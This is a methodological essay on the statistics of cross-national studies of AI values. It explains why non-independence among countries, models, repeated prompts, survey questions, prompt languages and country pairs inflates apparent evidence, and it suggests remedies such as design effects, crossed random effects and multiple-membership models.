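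*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further checks. The researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same local languages, and the underestimates remained. They also repeated the test with another theory of morality and data from 63 countries in 29 languages, with similar results. Many of the 63 are probably culturally related to the original 48, so the second test mainly shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one questionnaire. Atari suggests that estimates may be more accurate where the press is freer, such as in the Netherlands and Sweden. With 48 independent countries, a correlation of 0.28 between press freedom and accuracy would be significant at the 5% level, but with a design effect of 3 the correlation would have to be 0.50.

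The errors also tend to be similar in neighbouring countries. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that models stereotype the Middle East more than any other region. A single cause that several of its countries share, such as a habit of choosing high ratings on any questionnaire, could produce all of those errors. Dolan also notes that the researchers recruited the main human sample online, so in poorer countries it may represent the more educated and connected people.

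### Thirty countries and 50,000 Europeans

A study from Ghent University shows which research questions researchers can and can't answer by surveying a large number of people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 20 times each. They then gave each of the 50,116 respondents an alignment score from 0 to 1 for every model.

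Swedes had the highest average and Bulgarians the lowest. The gap of 0.09 was larger than that between any two groups defined by education, income, religion or age. People in Scandinavia and central Europe generally scored above average, and those in some Balkan and Baltic countries scored below. The intervals in the main analysis reflect only the sampling of respondents. They are suitable for describing the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria, but not for supporting the broader claim that models match the more Western parts of Europe better, because the 30 countries fall into perhaps half a dozen groups, each with a common history.

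Wightman and colleagues then asked whether countries differ only because different kinds of people live in them. They reweighted each national sample so that its mix of education, occupation, religion and other traits resembled the whole survey's. This barely brought the countries' averages closer together, so composition explained little of the gaps. The reweighting removed between 3% and 16% of the variance between countries for nine of the ten models, and 28% for Mistral Large.

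A Bulgarian with the same education and type of job as a Swede still tends to score lower, so education and job type alone don't explain the gap between the countries. Most cross-national studies can't address that explanation. National wealth could still explain the gap, because the survey records household income in tenths of each country's own distribution, and a Bulgarian and a Swede in the same tenth can have very different incomes.

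Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, about as much as all 15 personal characteristics together. For most models, it explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions about basic personal values, which leave out topics such as gay rights and climate change. Much of the difference between countries may therefore reflect current politics more than deep-seated culture.

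In the same data, differences between countries can also look like effects of personal traits. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians. But most European Protestants live in the north and most Orthodox Christians in the south-east, so this difference is partly the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria again. Even with tens of thousands of respondents, it is hard to separate religion from country if few countries contain many Protestants and many Orthodox Christians. Comparing Protestant and Orthodox neighbours in Estonia or Latvia would be a better test.

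Wightman and colleagues checked their statistical models on held-back respondents from the same 30 countries, which gives little evidence of how well the models would work in a country outside the survey. They caution that the results may not hold in other parts of the world.

### Why the lean is safer than its cause

A search found no study of AI values that models the covariance between countries by language or geography. *The Culture Within* comes closest. Besides leaving out the English-speaking countries, it also compared the distances between 43 countries inside the models with the distances in the WVS. Countries with similar survey answers tended to be close together inside the models, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52. A further analysis removed the effects of three measures of geography before making the comparison. But these analyses test how models represent countries, and they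 don't correct a relationship between alignment and wealth for non-independence between countries.

The lack of such a study matters little for the claim that models lean West, because that claim is descriptive. It has held for models from 2020 to 2026, for surveys of general values, moral foundations and European opinion, and for developers on three continents. The models are not independent tests either, though, because they share so much training text. The safest version of the claim is that when the prompt doesn't name a country, models' answers are usually closer to those of people in English-speaking countries and north-western Europe than to those of people in the Middle East and much of Africa. "Western" is only a rough label for this pattern, since some East Asian societies, Mongolia and Slovakia also match well, and Bulgaria matches less well than Sweden.

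The cause is much less certain. The most popular explanation is training text, which is plausible because models learn from what people write. But Qi and colleagues found that the number of internet users in a country did not predict alignment. In Europe, models matched the people who spend the most time online better than average, as we would expect if training text were the cause, but they also matched the people who spend the least time online better than average.

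The developers' nationality is another possible explanation. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and American models with people from both countries and reported that American values persist in the Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1's low score for China fits that finding. These results count against the simple idea that models take on the values of the country where their developers work. They don't separate the effects of training text from those of human feedback, since Chinese developers may also have used English text or the output of American models.

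Wealth, democracy, education and internet freedom also remain possible explanations, and the single-event problem makes them hard to separate. Repeating the correlation with a newer model and the same 65 countries will reproduce the pattern without explaining it. A researcher can safely write that a model's answers are closer to those of Swedes than to those of Bulgarians. Showing that this is because Sweden is richer, or because Swedes write more online, would take an experiment that changes the text or feedback used to train the model and keeps the countries the same.

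## Models, languages, questions and country pairs are related too

Countries are only one dimension of the data in a study of AI values. A researcher who scores ten models from four developers on 65 countries has 650 rows, but each country has ten of those rows, so wealth takes only 65 different values. Suppose the ten models' scores for a country correlate at 0.9 after the researcher subtracts each model's average. The design effect for a claim about wealth is then 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the 650 rows hold about as much information as 71 independent ones. Ties between countries lower that figure further.

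The simplest remedy is to average the ten scores for each country and analyse the 65 averages. The slope for wealth stays the same, and the corrections for geography and language apply as before. To keep the differences between models, a researcher can fit crossed random effects, in which each row belongs to both a country and a model:

$$y_{cm}=\alpha+(\beta+b_m)x_c+C_c+M_m+\varepsilon_{cm}$$

Here $C_c$ is the country's departure from the line, $M_m$ is the model's, and $b_m$ lets the slope for wealth differ between models. *DEPART* (2026) fits a larger version to 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It gives models separate slopes only for a predictor that depends on how each model splits text into tokens, because the other predictors are properties of the language alone. I would not extend that reasoning to wealth, because some models may favour rich countries more than other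 models do, even though a country's wealth is the same for every model.

### Models have relatives

Developers train models on much the same web text, build new models from the weights of older ones, and sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Reusing text or weights resembles cultural descent, and distillation resembles borrowing between cultures.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, inferred family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models from their outputs. They gave models the same unfinished texts and recorded how often each continuation appeared. The similarity of two models is

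$$S=\frac{\sum pq}{\sqrt{\sum p^2\,\sum q^2}}$$

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for a continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all texts. Suppose the only text is "My favourite drink is". If one model continues with "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20%, and the other splits evenly, *S* is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5) = 0.86.

The method recovered the known tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B and mostly grouped the other models by family. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model close together, although they come from different developers, probably because all three were trained on versions of the same web archive. Similarities between models also predicted the benchmark scores of model families that Yax and colleagues held out, with an average correlation of 0.68.

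A table of these similarities is always a valid covariance matrix, so a researcher can use it for the $M_m$ just as they would use a linguistic proximity matrix for countries. But ten models are too few to estimate how much of the variation follows the tree, and a tree represents distillation poorly.

Shared errors are another sign of dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, but that baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If models choose one wrong option in 60% of errors and the other two in 20% each, independent models agree 44% of the time. Differences in plausibility can't easily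 explain the most extreme case, in which a Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

In a second set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even across developers, so a study of the ten best models may contain less independent information than a study of ten mediocre ones.

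*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) turns such correlations into an effective number of models. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine were therefore worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.2$$

independent judges. At that correlation, no number of additional models would raise the figure above 1/0.391 = 2.6. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) arrives at 1.6 independent evaluations from five models, but its calculation counts all agreement as dependence. Five models that were independently right about every package would look like complete copies of one another. Answers to value questions have no such key, so it is harder still to separate a common source from a sensible common answer.

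*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek against an answer key, using ten yes-or-no questions about the features of each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If the questions were equally hard and the errors independent, each model would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors. The models also tended to err on the same features, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

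Fukui attributes the agreement to the text that all four models learned from. Shared text is a plausible source, but 44% of the shared errors concern a single feature, whether a script is "used for religion". People have written religious texts in many scripts, so the models may be applying a broader definition than the database does. Without this feature, 97 shared errors remain and the correlations still average 0.87. A shared tendency to answer yes could explain some of those errors, since wrong yeses outnumber wrong noes by 1.77 to 1. Under any of these explanations, the same answer from four developers' models is much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations.

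Researchers should first look for duplicate models. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 225 everyday dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 dilemmas that both answered. After removing duplicates, researchers can leave out one developer at a time, as with clusters of countries. Claims about types of developer need many developers. With two Chinese and two American developers, a one-sided randomisation test can't give a p-value below 1/6. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) sensibly recommends treating comparisons between so few models as descriptions of the models tested.

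### A thousand answers to one prompt

Atari and colleagues asked GPT each question 1,000 times. If a model picks an option half the time, 1,000 samples estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. These samples don't show how another model would answer, or how the same model would answer a reworded question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that separate completions can be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but unlike answers from different people, they all come from the same parameters and training.

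Didenko and colleagues found that repeating a question to the same model can add little independent data. They ran each dilemma 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, and obtained between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers per model. Because a model nearly always repeated its earlier choice, these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers, about one per dilemma.

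More runs help less than researchers might expect even when answers vary. With *Q* questions and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Q}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{R}\right]$$

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same question. As *R* grows, the bracket approaches ρ, not zero. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error by 23% at the lower value and by under 3% at the higher one.

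Varying the prompt is a better use of the budget. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five models, all since superseded, and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They also revisited a study that had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not replicate when indifference was also an option.

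Suppose rewording a question shifts a model's average answer by a standard deviation of 0.10, and single answers to one wording vary by 0.20 (both figures are invented). A thousand answers to one wording leave a standard error of 0.10. Fifty answers to each of 20 wordings also make a thousand, but the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{20}+\frac{0.20^2}{1000}}=0.023$$

When the prompt names no country, the researcher compares one set of model answers with all 65 surveys, so a change of wording can shift all 65 alignment scores. The standard error across countries doesn't include this shared variation, so it understates the uncertainty. A researcher should repeat the whole analysis for each wording and report how much the slope for wealth varies.

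*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* proposes a check for single questions. The check adds the variation due to random seeds and to wording, then divides the sum by the spread between models. If the ratio is above 1, the question mostly measures noise.

### Questions that come in groups

Survey questions overlap too. A model that accepts divorce will probably accept abortion and casual sex, so three such questions are not three independent tests of its values. Miller (2024) adapted the clustered standard error to model evaluations, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recounts. For *n* questions in groups *g*, with score $s_i$ on question *i* and average score $\bar s$, it is

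$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_g\Bigl(\sum_{i\in g}(s_i-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

Suppose six questions form three pairs, and both questions score 0.8 in the first pair, 0.6 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The deviations from the mean of 0.7 add up to 0.2, −0.2 and 0 in the three pairs, which gives a clustered standard error of 0.047. Treating the six questions as independent gives 0.033. The clustered formula needs many groups, and Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50. The WVS questionnaire has only 14 thematic sections, so leaving out one section at a time is a useful second check.

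The relations between answers can also be informative. Libovický calculated how strongly answers to each pair of 143 WVS questions correlate across people in a country and across runs of a model, then measured the distances between the resulting tables of correlations. Pairs of countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The version of Mistral whose average answers were closest to Americans' was 1.62 from the United States, so it combined opinions differently from Americans despite having similar averages.

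The size of that gap is uncertain. In each run, the model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. With 30 runs, for example, unrelated questions also correlate by chance at around 0.2 in either direction, which inflates the distance.

A finding can also depend on one group of questions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 acts are, in the survey languages of 92 countries and territories. The model's answers placed Western and other countries closer together than people's answers did. The 13 questions fell into four groups, and the effect came mainly from the group on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. The result is therefore more about sexual and medical ethics than about morality in general.

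### One prompt language for twelve countries

Vicario and colleagues asked each question ten times per language, then built each country's score from the languages of its survey. Twelve of their countries and territories, from Argentina to Venezuela, used only Spanish, so they all have the same model answers and the 66 distances between them are zero. Seven countries used only Arabic, which adds another 21 zeros. The model scores therefore can't reflect any real difference between Mexicans and Chileans, even if the model contains information about it.

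The remedy is to add a random effect for each prompt language. A language tree would poorly predict how these effects covary here, since the model's answers did not cluster by language family. But if only one country uses a language, no statistical model can separate the language's effect from the country's. Eriksson and colleagues avoided this problem for four societies by prompting the model about all four in each society's language. Within one language, any effect of that language on how the model uses the scale is the same for all four societies, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

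### Country pairs

Studies of distances between countries have even more rows. Sixty-five countries form 65 × 64/2 = 2,080 pairs, and each country appears in 64 of them. If the Norwegian sample is unusual, all 64 of Norway's distances will be inaccurate.

A multiple-membership model handles this by letting each row belong to two countries:

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta x_{ij}+\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

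Here $y_{ij}$ is the distance between countries *i* and *j* in the model's answers, $x_{ij}$ is a predictor such as the distance between their capitals, and $u_i$ measures how far country *i* tends to be from all the others. Suppose the country effects account for half of the variance. Two pairs that share a country then correlate at 0.25, and each pair shares a country with 126 others. For an average distance, the design effect is 1 + 126 × 0.25 = 32.5, so the 2,080 pairs give as much information as 64 independent pairs. For a correlation between two kinds of distance, each with that structure, the design effect is 1 + 126 × 0.25² = 8.9, which is equivalent to having 234 independent pairs.

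*The Culture Within* found a correlation of 0.25 between distance and survey differences across 903 country pairs. If the pairs were independent, that correlation would be almost 8 standard errors from zero. Under the assumptions used above, it is about 3 standard errors from zero, which would still be significant, but this does not yet account for ties between countries.

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two older language models to measure how differently 81 languages arrange 196 basic concepts. They analysed the 3,240 language pairs with a multiple-membership model. Less closely related languages differed more in all four groups of concepts, while geographic distance had a consistent effect only for the sociocultural group.

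Their model leaves some dependence in place. Each pair of languages supplies four rows, one per group of concepts, and eight when they pool the two language models, but there is no effect for the pair itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also treat the $u_i$ as independent, although Dutch and Afrikaans probably differ from Marathi in much the same way. The brms package can fit the country version, and its `mm` term also accepts a linguistic proximity matrix for the country effects:

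```
distance ~ predictor + (1 | mm(country1, country2))
```

Vicario and colleagues report no significance tests, so their distances are still valid as a description of GPT-4o-mini. But the number of pairs adds little support for a broader claim. If 30 of the 92 places count as Western, there are 1,860 pairs that match a Western place with a non-Western one. A single tendency to give Western-style answers about sex and medicine in every language would shrink most of those distances together.

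They also found that distances within the Western and non-Western groups grew slightly, except between countries with the same language. Random variation in the model's answers could produce this pattern. If single answers vary by 1 point on the 10-point scale, averages of ten answers in two languages will typically differ by about 0.45 points even if the language itself has no effect. Countries with the same language share the same ten answers, so there is no such gap between them. Randomly splitting the answers for one language and measuring the distance between the halves, much as Didenko and colleagues did for their dilemmas, would show how large this effect is.

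### Twenty-one countries with one language

Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested whether ten models know which words each country uses, for example that a car is a *coche* in Spain and often a *carro* in Latin America. For each model and each of two question formats, Kawasaki regressed the 21 country scores on the amount of digital text from the country and on how much its vocabulary differs from Spain's. The amount of text generally mattered more for yes-or-no questions, and the difference in vocabulary mattered more for multiple choice.

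These regressions treat Honduras and El Salvador as unrelated. A matrix based on languages would not help, since it would make nearly all 21 countries equally close. Dialect areas are more useful, and an earlier study that Kawasaki builds on used seven of them. If each area had three countries, with a correlation of 0.6 within areas for both variables, the 21 countries would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. A simple correlation would then have to reach 0.57 to be significant, instead of 0.43. Kawasaki calls the regressions exploratory and warns that single countries could sway the results.

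The ten models and two formats provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would. All ten models had their lowest multiple-choice score on Chile, but they were all graded against the same set of expert labels for Chile, so an error in those labels would lower every score. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o's country ranking correlated at 0.87 with Gemini's but at only 0.04 with Ministral's. For six of the ten models, the rankings from the two formats correlated at less than 0.20. Equatorial Guinea came last on average in one format and third in the other, so two studies that each used a different format would have reached opposite conclusions about that country.
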